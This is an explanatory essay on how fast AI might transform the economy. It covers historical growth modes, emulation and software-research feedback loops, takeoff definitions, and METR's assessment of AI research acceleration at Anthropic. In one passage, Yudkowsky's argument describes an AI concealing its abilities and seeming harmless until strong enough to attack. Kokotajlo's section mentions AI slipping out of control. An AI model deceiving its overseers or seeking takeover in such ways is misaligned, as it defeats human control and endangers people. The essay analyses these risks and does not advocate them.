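Hanson's data consist of 54 estimates of world output, most of which are not based on direct measurements of output. The economist Brad DeLong calculated the older figures from population estimates, assuming that incomes stayed near subsistence, as they did. For years before 10,000 BCE, Hanson replaced DeLong's figures with two newer population estimates. The researchers who supplied them reported that genetic evidence "cannot reject exponential growth" in that period. The evidence is therefore consistent with steady growth but doesn't show that it happened.

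Even if every figure were right, we would have only two changes of growth mode to learn from. Hanson added a third by going back to animals, whose largest brains doubled in size about every 34 million years. The jump in growth rate from there to human foragers was also more than a hundredfold. But brain size isn't output, and he could have chosen some other quantity.

Hanson has tried to test the idea against prehistory. Many archaeologists used to think modern human behaviour appeared suddenly about 50,000 years ago. In *Testing My Growth Model*, he predicted that growth had instead accelerated smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until farming was near full speed about 5,000 years ago. He cited finds that point to gradual change, including stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than expected and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with objects typical of much later sites.

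These finds are evidence against a sudden revolution, but they provide little evidence about growth rates. They also fit poorly with his earlier account. If the change to farming took 95,000 years rather than a few millennia, it no longer supports a switch that takes only a few months. It still supports a switch of several years, because 95,000 years is less than half of one foraging-era doubling, and a similar share of 15 years is about six years.

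Roodman interpreted much the same history as one continuous acceleration rather than a series of modes. When he plotted world output against the time left until 2050, with both scales logarithmic, the points lay close to a straight line, and the farming and industrial revolutions appeared only as what he called "gentle undulations".

Hanson also tried a curve of this kind. His best version reached infinity in 2004 and missed the data by 10% on average, much more than his own models did. The comparison is a little unfair to the curve, since it has at most three adjustable numbers and his preferred model has eight.

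But Roodman's tests partly support Hanson. Writing for Open Philanthropy, Roodman fitted his model to the data up to 1700 and simulated what might come next. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even when the model included the growth just before. So growth in the nineteenth century looks like a break with the past. Since 1990, output has instead been lower than the model predicted. It is also a problem for the smooth curve that its date for infinite output depends on the period used to fit it, as AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* found. Data from 1300 to 1950 put the date in the later twentieth century.

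The two readings differ mainly in how much warning there would be. If Hanson's modes kept replacing one another, each much faster than the last, they would also add up to a singularity, as Roodman noted. But on Roodman's curve, the acceleration would be visible for decades. An economy on course to reach infinite output in 2047 would double between 2019 and 2028, then reach annual doublings about three years before the end and monthly doublings about three months before it. At 3% a year, output grows by only about 30% between 2019 and 2028, so the world is already well behind that curve. Hanson's model can't be tested this early, because growth can stay ordinary until the new mode is large enough to show up in total output.

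Bryan Caplan, an economist and Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, thinks neither the history nor the mechanism comes close to justifying monthly doubling. Writing for Econlib in 2016, he called it the book's "single craziest claim". He argued that almost all fantastic claims are false, so this one starts with a probability near zero, and a couple of rough arguments can't raise it much. He would be amazed if emulations even doubled the growth rate. He also listed obstacles, such as zoning laws, natural resources, and any essential task that emulations did badly and people had to do at their usual speed. In a follow-up for Econlib, he said the world economy would never double in a year, let alone in a month.

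In a comment on the follow-up, Yudkowsky asked what bottleneck would be impossible to double in a year, whatever the technology. Another reader pointed out that an emulation needs only computers, electricity and a connected building, and saw no reason why all three couldn't double in a month. In the 2000 paper, Hanson had already answered the objection that his forecast sounded fantastic by observing that a correct forecast of either earlier transition would have sounded just as fantastic beforehand.

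Caplan is right that the evidence for a doubling time of one month is thin, but a near-zero probability of any great acceleration is hard to defend. Changes of growth mode look extremely rare if we count years, since there have been only two in two million years, but the economy doubled only about 26 times in that period. If a new mode depends on the economy reaching some size, as Hanson suggests, it is better to count doublings. Another acceleration is then fairly plausible, though its speed is very uncertain. Ruling one out, as Caplan does, requires at least as much confidence as predicting a one-month doubling time, as Hanson does.

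### Would emulated researchers make it faster?

Carl Shulman, a researcher who took part in the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, made the opposite criticism, that the transition Hanson described was too slow and too orderly.

*Emulations Go Foom* (Hanson 2008) describes how the first emulations would reach the market. Once a project with a 1% chance of success costs less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups try. Most run out of money within a decade. When one succeeds, its emulation is far too expensive to sell, but its rivals are probably no more than a year behind. The leaders then look for shortcuts in the software, which cut the cost by several factors of ten before the easy savings run out. Emulations go on sale once they cost less than the people they copy. Regulators take months or years to approve them, and employers need time to reorganise around them. The economy then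 settles into its new growth rate.

Shulman's *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (2008) focuses on the point when an emulation first costs less than a skilled worker. The first skilled workers it could replace are the engineers who built it. Until then, the project would have had a few thousand staff. If a government gave it a large share of the country's server farms, it could run many millions of copies of its best people at once and have them all work on making emulations cheaper. Each saving would allow more copies on the same machines.

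Shulman expressed this as an equation:

ds/dt = h × e(s)

Here s is the research done so far, in researcher-years, h is the amount of hardware, and e is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run, which rises as research accumulates. If e rises in proportion to s, research doubles at regular intervals. If e rises faster than that, each doubling takes less time than the last, and if it rises more slowly, each takes longer.

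Shulman argued that steady growth would need just the right relation between e and s, and that ten times as much hardware would cause an "immediate explosion". His equation doesn't support the claim about hardware, because more hardware speeds everything up by the same factor but can't turn slowing growth into accelerating growth. If research was doubling every year, ten times the hardware would make it double about every five weeks. That pace could last only while there were still efficiency gains to find, and a program can only get so efficient.

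Yudkowsky didn't see how anyone could make an emulation a thousand times cheaper without understanding how it worked, and he thought anyone who did understand it could also make it smarter. Hanson answered that the first emulations would probably copy far more detail than they needed, so engineers could leave much of it out.

Hanson and Shulman also disagreed about secrecy. Hanson thought information about progress would leak, as it usually does between human projects, so no group would get far ahead. Shulman replied that companies and armies have kept important secrets for months or years, and that a workforce copied from a few loyal people might be unusually good at keeping them. Hanson doubted copies would stay so loyal, and asked whether Shulman had ever watched twins fight. He also compared Shulman's warnings of a takeover to "crazy paranoid rants", but this didn't answer the point about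 hardware.

That point is the strongest part of Shulman's case. A company that can copy its best engineers will surely do so. Hanson also expected fast emulations to work on improving emulations and computer chips, but only once an economy of emulations was already thriving. Shulman's engineers start as soon as a copy costs less than a skilled worker. How abrupt the change would be depends on how much computing power is already available, and the world has built far more of it since 2008. But running one emulation a thousand times faster takes about as much hardware as running a thousand at normal speed, so a project can't have millions of copies and enormous speed-ups until it has a great deal of hardware. Cheaper emulations are also only a first step toward a larger economy. Shulman thought that emulations could set up the necessary infrastructure within days, but he gave no more detail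 than Vinge had about how they would do it.

### Emulations and other AI

Engineers are still a long way from emulating a human brain. Besides a detailed scan, they would need recordings of the neurons' activity. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, nobody had yet recorded the activity of at least 95% of the individual neurons in any animal's brain. Researchers were collecting enough data to try emulating brains with fewer than a million neurons, such as those of fruit flies and young zebrafish.

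The best-studied case is the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. In 2011 David Dalrymple wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if simulating it was still an open problem in 2020. He gave up his project in 2012, and Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* (2025) reported that the problem was still open. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 Launched* describes some progress, including models that reproduce particular worm behaviours and models of the whole fruit fly brain that reproduce the activity of known circuits.

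Cost is the main obstacle to mapping larger brains. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate from the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, for a mouse brain with 70 million neurons. Imaging it would cost $200–300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Checking the computer's tracing by hand would cost another $7–21 billion. Better software could remove much of the checking cost, and *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* projects that mapping will cost about $1 a neuron by 2030. At that price, mapping a human brain, which has roughly 86 billion neurons, would still cost about $86 billion.

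A map of the brain's wiring wouldn't be enough to emulate it, either, because current maps show which neurons connect but not the key proteins that help determine how each connection behaves. In 2008 Hanson thought that fast enough computers and scanners might be a few decades away and that good models of neurons could take longer. Scientists quoted in the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* still put a human emulation a few decades away.

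Hanson also guessed that copying the brain was the best chance of human-level machines within a century. That guess now looks wrong. AI systems not copied from brains already do a large amount of paid mental work, while emulation researchers are still working on flies and worms.

Much of Hanson's argument doesn't depend on emulations. The historical pattern concerns growth rates, whatever causes them, and in *AI Risk Again* he applied it to AI in general, including forms much more alien than a copied person. A company can copy a trained AI model as easily as it could copy an emulated engineer. AI also gets cheaper to run as computers improve, and Hanson pointed out that better algorithms have helped computing almost as much as better hardware. Shulman's equation also works if the researchers are AI systems, provided they can do all of the research.

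Hanson expected emulations to take over most jobs at nearly the same time because they would have a person's mix of abilities. That expectation is harder to apply to today's AI systems, which have a very different mix. The same system may prove a difficult theorem and then mishandle an office task that a new employee would learn in a week. Such systems take over some parts of a job years before others. Until they can do the rest, they make the person who does it more valuable, as cars made car designers more valuable. Automation would then spread unevenly across jobs, and growth could speed up over many years instead of three.

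## Years or decades: the case for a gradual transition

People call two very different forecasts "gradual". In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, argued that AI would transform the economy over several years, and that growth would break every record before the most powerful systems existed. His forecast is closer to Hanson's than to that of Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread over decades, much as electricity did.

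### Doubling in four years before doubling in one

Christiano defined slow takeoff so that people could check it against statistics. Under his definition, world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He also expected an eight-year doubling to come before a two-year doubling.

A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) lists past doublings of world output, using Roodman's data. The fastest took 15 years and ended in 1977. The middle stage of a "slow" takeoff would therefore be almost four times as fast as that postwar doubling.

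Davidson divides the length of each doubling by the length of the next one. He calls a takeoff fast if that ratio reaches 4 and slow if it stays at 2 or below. In 2017, Christiano guessed it would be about 2. At that ratio, starting from today's doubling time of 23 years, the next doublings would take roughly 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 years. In Davidson's table the ratio was between 2 and 3 for the four doublings that ended between 1500 and 1913, and it has been below 2 ever since.

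AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found them only before 3000 BC, most likely between 10,000 and 4000 BC and again in the thousand years after that. This mostly supports Christiano, but the exceptions fall in the period when farming was spreading. Hanson counts only two changes of growth mode in human history, and one of them seems to have been an exception to Christiano's pattern.

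Even a takeoff that obeys the rule could feel very sudden. A calculation in the discussion of *A slow takeoff might still look fast* assumes that machines can do anything people do, so that total output is human output plus machine output. If machine output triples every year, the first one-year doubling comes when machines go from matching human output to producing three times as much. Over the four years before that, machine output has grown from almost nothing to the human level, which by itself nearly doubles the total. Ordinary growth in human output supplies the rest, so the takeoff just qualifies as slow. With human output growing at 3% a year, the figures look like this, after rounding:

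| Year | Human output | Machine output | Total | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 | |
| 1 | 103 | 4 | 107 | 6% |
| 2 | 106 | 13 | 119 | 11% |
| 3 | 109 | 38 | 147 | 24% |
| 4 | 113 | 113 | 225 | 53% |
| 5 | 116 | 338 | 454 | 102% |

Davidson also measures takeoff by how long growth takes to rise from 5% to 20% a year, which in this case is about two years. A government that noticed something odd in the first year's figures would have about three years before the economy began doubling every year.

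If machine output grew tenfold each year instead, the first one-year doubling would begin when machines produced only about an eighth as much as people. Total output would have risen by only about a quarter in the previous four years, so the takeoff would count as fast. Under these assumptions, the dividing line between slow and fast takeoffs is roughly a threefold yearly increase in machine output.

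### The argument from weaker versions

Christiano's main argument is that a slightly worse version of almost anything is easier to make. If many people are trying to build a machine that could double world output in a year, somebody should first build one that could raise it by 50%. He thought the weaker machine would probably come years before the stronger one.

Investors have a reason to fund AI systems of intermediate ability. Suppose a company could raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, half the money might have bought one that could transform the world but not take it over, and its owner would have had six months of enormous profits. A sudden takeoff would require everyone to have passed up that opportunity.

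He applied the same reasoning to machines that improve themselves. Before any AI is excellent at AI research, there should be one that is mediocre at it. At some point AI would double the speed of the field. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. Progress would still keep accelerating, but from a pace that people could follow.

Yudkowsky replied in September 2021, first with a commentary on Christiano's essay and then in an online argument with him. He granted that every invention has precursors but denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the effect. Nobody ran a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used nearly all the same ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. Chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that people have, but they can't travel even a tenth of the way to the Moon.

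Christiano replied to the chimpanzee argument that chimpanzees weren't selected for skill with technology, so large improvements could go unused for millions of years. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares this to a company that designs brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it opens one, sales shoot up overnight. AI developers do try to make their systems useful, so they are less likely to miss such an easy gain.

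Yudkowsky thought this missed what the example proves. A fairly small change to an ape's brain made mathematics, engineering and much else possible at once, so such changes exist, whether or not anyone is looking for them. That seems right, but it gives little idea of how likely AI developers are to stumble on one. So far, useful but badly flawed systems have come out years before better ones and earned money in the meantime, much as Christiano expected.

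Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to find something to bet on and mostly failed. Christiano's rough forecast was that Codex, OpenAI's new program for writing code, might soon bring in somewhat under $10 million a year and then double its income annually. That would come to about $320 million by 2026, and programmers now spend many times as much on AI tools. He also expected trillions of dollars to go into AI before the decisive systems arrived, which Yudkowsky said was nearly impossible under his own model. Companies now spend hundreds of billions a year on AI chips and data centres. Christiano's revenue forecast was too low, but he was right that heavy investment would come first. He was never certain of a slow takeoff, and still gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance.

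### Capability without output

Yudkowsky's other argument, which doesn't require a sudden leap in technology, is that AI could improve for years while laws and habits kept most of the benefit out of the economic statistics. He said scientists can already design a vaccine in a day and the rest of the wait is for permission to sell it, so a machine that designed one in an hour would hardly help. Laws that block new houses and self-driving cars would limit AI's benefit in the same way. He expected growth to stay near 5% a year until a superintelligent AI, which wouldn't need permission to act, killed everyone.

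A capable AI might also hide its abilities. If it expected people to shut it down, it would have a reason to seem harmless until it was strong enough to win. Yudkowsky pointed out that an AI able to conceal 95% of its actions would wait, while one able to conceal all of them might attack. A small gain in ability would then cause a very large change in behaviour.

Christiano found it hard to believe that every country would refuse to allow more factories, solar panels, robots and mines, and he expected any country that allowed them to grow very fast. His argument is persuasive over the long run but less so over two or three years, because even a willing government needs time to change its laws and connect new power stations.

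Events in 2026 fit parts of Yudkowsky's account, because AI capability ran ahead of both expectations and economic output. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi (2026) quotes Yudkowsky, who thought the methods should extend to anything with a definite test, including improving AI, and noted that a week earlier forecasters had still expected the proof in 2035. The world economy grew at its usual rate. But forecasters can be badly wrong about a technology that is improving smoothly, and a computer can check a proof far more easily than it can check most paid work.

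### Davidson's three years

Davidson tried to replace the analogies with a calculation. He separated how fast AI capabilities improve from how fast their effects spread. He thought the effects mattered more but were harder to forecast, so his main measure is of capability. It is the time from when AI could readily take over 20% of the thinking people do for pay until it could take over all of it.

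He weighted each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. A task counts as readily automated if an organisation could profitably hand it to AI within a year of making that a priority, and there are enough chips to replace everyone who does it. The definition includes the cognitive tasks in manual jobs, such as when a plumber looks at the leak, chooses a plan and decides from second to second what to do next.

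Davidson assumed that AI would be cheaper than people almost as soon as it could do a task. In his example, a chip that rented for $1 an hour did about a tenth of the calculations per second commonly estimated for the human brain, so computing power equal to a brain's cost $10 an hour. He acknowledged that heavy demand could push chip prices up, and that the first system able to do a task might be expensive to run.

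The length of the takeoff then depends on how much more computing power it takes to automate all tasks than to automate the first 20%, and on how quickly the effective supply grows through higher spending, better chips and better software. If the last tasks needed 10,000 times as much and the supply grew tenfold a year, the takeoff would last four years. It would be shorter if AI was already doing part of the research, because the supply would grow faster.

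*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports Davidson's estimate of about three years, with significantly superhuman AI less than a year later. The essay compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, whose slopes are perfectly continuous.

He was less sure about output. His best guess was that a couple of doublings would each be three or four times as fast as the one before, and that later ones would each be slightly less than twice as fast. He also gave more than a 20% chance that some doubling would be more than eight times as fast as the one before. In one of his examples, successive doublings take 24, 8, 2 and 1 years, so the economy grows eightfold in the last eleven years.

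In his model, an infinite supply of cognitive work would raise world output only about fourfold if machines, buildings and technology stayed as they were. Further growth would have to wait for new equipment or inventions.

Davidson made the three-year estimate in 2023, using a model that combined spending, chips and software. His later work with Forethought focuses on software improvement as a feedback loop that might run by itself on existing chips. If that loop is strong, three years could be too long. The start of the three years is also hard to identify. Davidson admitted that nobody could directly measure the share of tasks AI could automate, so people may disagree for years about whether the period has begun.

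### A century of biology in a decade

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, also expects enormous change within years. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, quotes his prediction that AI will let biologists make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. At that tenfold speed-up, biologists would make only about six weeks of ordinary progress in Vinge's 100 hours.

In a 2024 essay, Amodei rejected the idea that very capable AI would transform the world in seconds or days. Cells divide and animals age at their own speed, and many experiments can't start until the previous one has finished. Sometimes the data needed to answer a question don't exist, and even a brilliant mind can't deduce them. Some systems are too chaotic to predict far ahead. Laws, habits and the need for volunteers slow clinical trials, and even very capable AI can't break the laws of physics.

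He thought extra intelligence would at first run into all these limits but gradually find ways past some of them, for instance by inventing experiments that take less time or need fewer animals.

This is a better account of delay than anything Vinge offered, but the factor of ten is still a guess, and it comes from a man whose company sells AI. It also refers to discoveries, and a drug discovered in year five may not reach most patients until year ten or later. Even then, the gain in health might barely show up in economic output.

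### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal, and they expect it to have large effects. They also mean the word as advice, because they think people can and should keep AI under their control as a tool. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent.

Their case for decades rests on the stages between a new method and its everyday use, each moving at its own speed. In an example from Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, a better language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion is law firms using the tool throughout their work. A faster research laboratory speeds up invention, but a firm's partners may not approve the tool any sooner.

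Narayanan compares the adoption of AI with the electrification of factories. Early owners often replaced a large steam engine with a large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came decades later, when firms gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the work. They also had to train workers and managers differently.

Adoption can stall for reasons unrelated to the technology. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century equipment even though the drawbacks are obvious. They think AI will often speed up the parts of a job that earlier software had already made quick, while the slow part stays slow. In fields such as law, both sides may use the time they save to produce more documents for each other.

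They also distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can give hundreds of millions of people a new feature overnight, but most of them may hardly use it. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used one on a given day.

These arguments don't depend on AI progress slowing down. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their thesis. They argued that the transition would take decades even if AI could improve itself, because better software can't remove obstacles that lie outside the software. In a footnote, though, they admitted that they were more likely to be wrong if AI did start improving itself.

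That admission has become more prominent. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds "unless and until" something like self-improvement makes the future unlike the past. He now takes the possibility seriously, but he doesn't believe anything a company achieves in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

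In September 2026 Anthropic published a chart of how much of its own development work AI was doing, and some readers took it as a sign of an intelligence explosion. Narayanan answered with the example of programming. A year earlier, many people had expected software output to soar once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many teams have since reached that point. They release software somewhat faster, but they still need people, and it isn't clear that users are much better off. He expects the same in other office work, with AI taking over whatever people can specify as a task and people doing the work in between that nobody knows how to write down.

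This is the best evidence so far for the slow view, because the predicted explosion didn't follow when the capability arrived. But it covers only about a year, and AI may yet become able to do the parts in between. Narayanan himself set aside the current weaknesses of AI systems as researchers because he thought developers might soon overcome them.

The comparison with electricity also has a weakness. Unlike a motor, human-level AI could redesign the factory around itself, train the staff and write the permit application. It could also run a new firm that had no old habits to unlearn. Davidson thought that delays might shrink as AI became more capable, in which case its effects would catch up with its abilities instead of trailing them by a fixed number of years. That would shorten a decades-long transition, though probably not to months, because better applications don't necessarily make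 a permit office decide faster.

### Kokotajlo's objection to GDP

Yudkowsky, like Narayanan and Kapoor, thinks that regulators and institutions will keep AI from raising output quickly, so all three expect several more years of fairly ordinary growth. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people will have time to adapt, while Yudkowsky concludes that disaster will come without an economic boom as a warning. Growth figures can't show which view is right, because both predict ordinary growth in those years.

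Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, generalized this argument. He thinks the important date is the point of no return, after which people can do little to change how things turn out. A group with much better AI might gain decisive military or political power, or an AI might slip out of control, before AI raised gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of output. He therefore objected to using GDP to date the arrival of powerful AI or to define how fast a takeoff is.

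History offers some support for the idea that power can shift quickly while the economy grows slowly. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. World output was then taking centuries to double, and nobody could have detected the conquest from the growth rate.

Davidson largely accepted the criticism. He called economic measures lagging indicators and warned that dangerous abilities might appear long before the economy showed any sign of them. He kept GDP as one measure because it tends to rise with military power and technology.

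Kokotajlo's record is a reason to take his forecasts about AI technology seriously and to be more careful with his forecasts about its social effects. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor describe his 2021 forecast's predictions about AI technology up to 2026 as "eerily accurate". He has acknowledged that its predictions about social effects were mostly in the wrong direction.

Kokotajlo's objection is strong against anyone who would wait for a boom before worrying. It leaves open how long the economy would take to change if people stayed in charge, and Christiano's definition is still a good way to frame that question. Kokotajlo also conceded that the point of no return could come well after growth had sped up.

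All these timetables depend on three factual questions. The first is whether AI can speed up AI research so much that each improvement brings the next one sooner. That would shorten Davidson's three years and might make something closer to Vinge's afternoon possible. The second is how fast factories, robots and power stations can multiply, because without more of them even unlimited thinking would soon stop raising output. The third is whether there are tasks that can't go faster or institutions that won't. If there are, the economy could still take decades to change, however capable AI becomes.

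## Can AI research speed itself up within months?

AI systems that do AI research could start the feedback loop that Yudkowsky compared to a nuclear reactor. Each gain in efficiency would let more AI researchers run on the same chips, as in Shulman's example of emulated engineers. Economists describe this loop in terms of research effort, which they can at least try to measure. But researchers find the easy improvements first, and each further one takes more work, which slows the loop.

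### Returns to research

Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort (all the research done so far) doubles. If S is efficiency and R is cumulative effort, S is proportional to R^r.

To double S, the company has to multiply R by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But the company also has twice as many AI researchers to do it, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many of them on the same chips. Each doubling therefore takes

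2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. If r is 1, the extra researchers exactly make up for the extra difficulty and progress continues at a steady pace. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and if r is below 1, each takes more.

The table assumes that AI does all the research, that the number of chips stays fixed and that the first doubling takes three months. It also assumes that a thousand AI researchers working side by side get a thousand times as much done as one.

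| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.63 times | 1.4 days | 8 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 32 days | 19 months |
| 1 | the same | 3 months | 2.5 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 14 months | over 6 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. Much of the dispute between people who expect months and people who expect years is about which row of the table is correct.

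For comparison, Forethought estimated that effective training compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency, had recently been doubling about every three months. At that pace, ten doublings take two and a half years. The loop would complete them in eight months at r = 3, but at r = 0.8 it would be slower than the recent pace, which companies achieved by buying more chips as well as improving their software.

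The 1.4 days in the top row looks too short, because training a large model takes weeks or months. A company could reduce this delay by using some of its efficiency gains to shorten training runs instead of making better models, and by improving other software that doesn't require retraining. Even so, the last few doublings would probably take longer than the formula predicts. Forethought estimated a theoretical top speed of about 100 times the recent pace, with effective compute doubling every day or so. Even at that speed, effective compute would double only about four times in Vinge's 100 hours.

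### Estimating r

Researchers estimate r by comparing past growth in software efficiency with past growth in research effort. If efficiency triples in a year while cumulative effort grows 2.5-fold, r is ln 3 / ln 2.5, or about 1.2. If effort actually grew fourfold, r is ln 3 / ln 4, or about 0.8. An error of that size in measuring effort is enough to change the prediction from a loop that speeds up to one that slows down.

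Such mistakes are easy to make. There is no agreed way to measure effort, which could be the number of researchers, their pay or the computing power they use. Efficiency usually means how much less computing power a new program needs to match an old one's score, which leaves out anything the old program couldn't do at all. This may make estimates of r too low, because a company with better software can run cleverer AI researchers as well as more of them. But past researchers also had more chips to experiment with every year. If some of the progress came from those chips, the estimates will be too high for a loop that has to run on a fixed number of them.

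Davidson co-wrote two papers on the problem for Forethought in 2025. He and Daniel Eth argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that the historical evidence made an r above 1 quite plausible, though far from certain. He and Tom Houlden ran many simulations in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, with values of r from about 0.4 to 3.6, centred near 1.2.

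With the assumptions in the table, ten doublings would take about seven and a half months at the top of that range (r = 3.6) and about 4,500 years at the bottom (r = 0.4). The chips would change long before 4,500 years had passed, so a very low r means in practice that the loop can't drive progress by itself. At the high end, raising r from 3 to 3.6 saves only about two weeks, because the first few doublings take up most of the time.

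Davidson and Houlden concluded that once AI could do all the research, there was about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress at the recent pace would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. Fitting three years into one requires an average speed-up of only three times.

These probabilities also depend on how much more efficient software can become before it reaches a limit. The paper's estimate of that limit comes from interviews about how far efficiency might improve beyond the level of the human brain. In a later comment, one author agreed with critics that the uncertainty was "way bigger" than the simulations allowed, and that really dramatic explosions should have been given more probability. That seems right, but such large uncertainty also means the limits could be closer than the paper assumed. The 60% and 20% are therefore best read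 as two informed people's judgement, with calculations used to keep it consistent.

### A year at OpenBrain

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published *AI 2027*, the most detailed account of how the loop might run. The scenario follows a fictional company called OpenBrain almost month by month.

"AI 2027" describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI agents make its software research 50% faster in early 2026. By March 2027 it has an AI that writes code better than any person, and it runs enough copies to match 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times normal speed. This makes research only four times as fast as it would be without AI, because programming is only part of the work. By September the company has 300,000 copies of an AI that is better at research than any human and thinks about fifty times as fast. Research is then also fifty times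 as fast as it would be without AI, so a year's worth of progress takes about a week. Superintelligence follows around the end of the year.

The scenario has AI research going from four times its normal pace to fifty times in only six months, even though it assumes a severe shortage of computing power. The 300,000 AI copies do as much thinking as 15 million people working at normal speed, a far larger research staff than any company has ever had. Most of that effort is wasted because the copies don't have enough chips to test their ideas. People who expect a runaway and people who don't disagree mainly about how much of the effort would really be wasted.

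### Experiments need chips

AI researchers have to try an idea for better software on a real model to see if it works, and that takes computing power. If the number of researchers grows a hundredfold while the number of chips stays the same, each researcher gets a hundredth as much computing power for experiments.

Economists would ask how easily more thinking can replace experiments. They measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is high if one input can easily take the place of the other and zero if it can't at all. A common formula for total research effort is

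E = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

where L is research labour and C is computing power for experiments. When σ is 1, the formula turns into E = √(LC). If both inputs start at 1 and only labour grows, total effort rises like this:

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
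| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

Below 1 there is always a ceiling that no number of brilliant AI researchers can get past without more chips. But the ceiling can be so high that it hardly matters for the first year or two. The rows for 0.83 and 1 are almost the same in the first column, so we would learn very little from early experience about which value is right.

Even without a ceiling, the shortage of chips makes runaway progress harder. At σ = 1, twice as many AI researchers do only 1.41 times as much research. If r measures the return on this combined effort, progress accelerates only when r is above 2, and an r of 3 gives a timetable no faster than r = 1.2 did before.

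One reply is that better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need. If a company can train the same model with half the computing power, it can run twice as many experiments of that kind on the same chips. AI researchers might also choose their experiments better, stop failing ones early and learn more from small models. But some ideas work in small models and fail in large ones. Researchers have to test ideas at nearly full size to find out which ones fail, and the largest models keep getting larger.

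In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chips and researchers looked like substitutes (σ above 1) when they measured raw computing power, but like complements (σ below 1) when they measured how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of the best models at the time. Which result applies depends on whether an experiment has to be that large to be useful.

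Neither estimate could be precise, because the data cover only four companies. The data also come from a period when labour and computing power both grew, so they are a poor guide to a company with a thousand times the labour and the same chips.

Faster programming has the same limit as the engineer's fast computer, which could save only the hours spent on calculation. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, wrote a post about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers. In the discussion of it, one reader pointed out that if programming takes half of a researcher's time and every piece of code needs as much other work as before, instant code can at most double total output. This is one reason a company can write vastly more code but discover only modestly more.

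### What METR found at Anthropic

Until recently this was mostly theory. The best evidence that the loop has begun comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, including test results for unreleased models.

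METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with a clear definition of success. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate draws on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Since October 2025 that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

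Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or its models are less specialised for such tests than its rivals' models.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, though it thought other causes had probably played a part in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the explanation. It also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

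Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The missing parts include METR's analysis of particular bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge the objection about computing power. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. But METR took no payment, and its staff saw far more than any other outsiders have, so their judgement deserves a good deal of weight even where they couldn't explain it.

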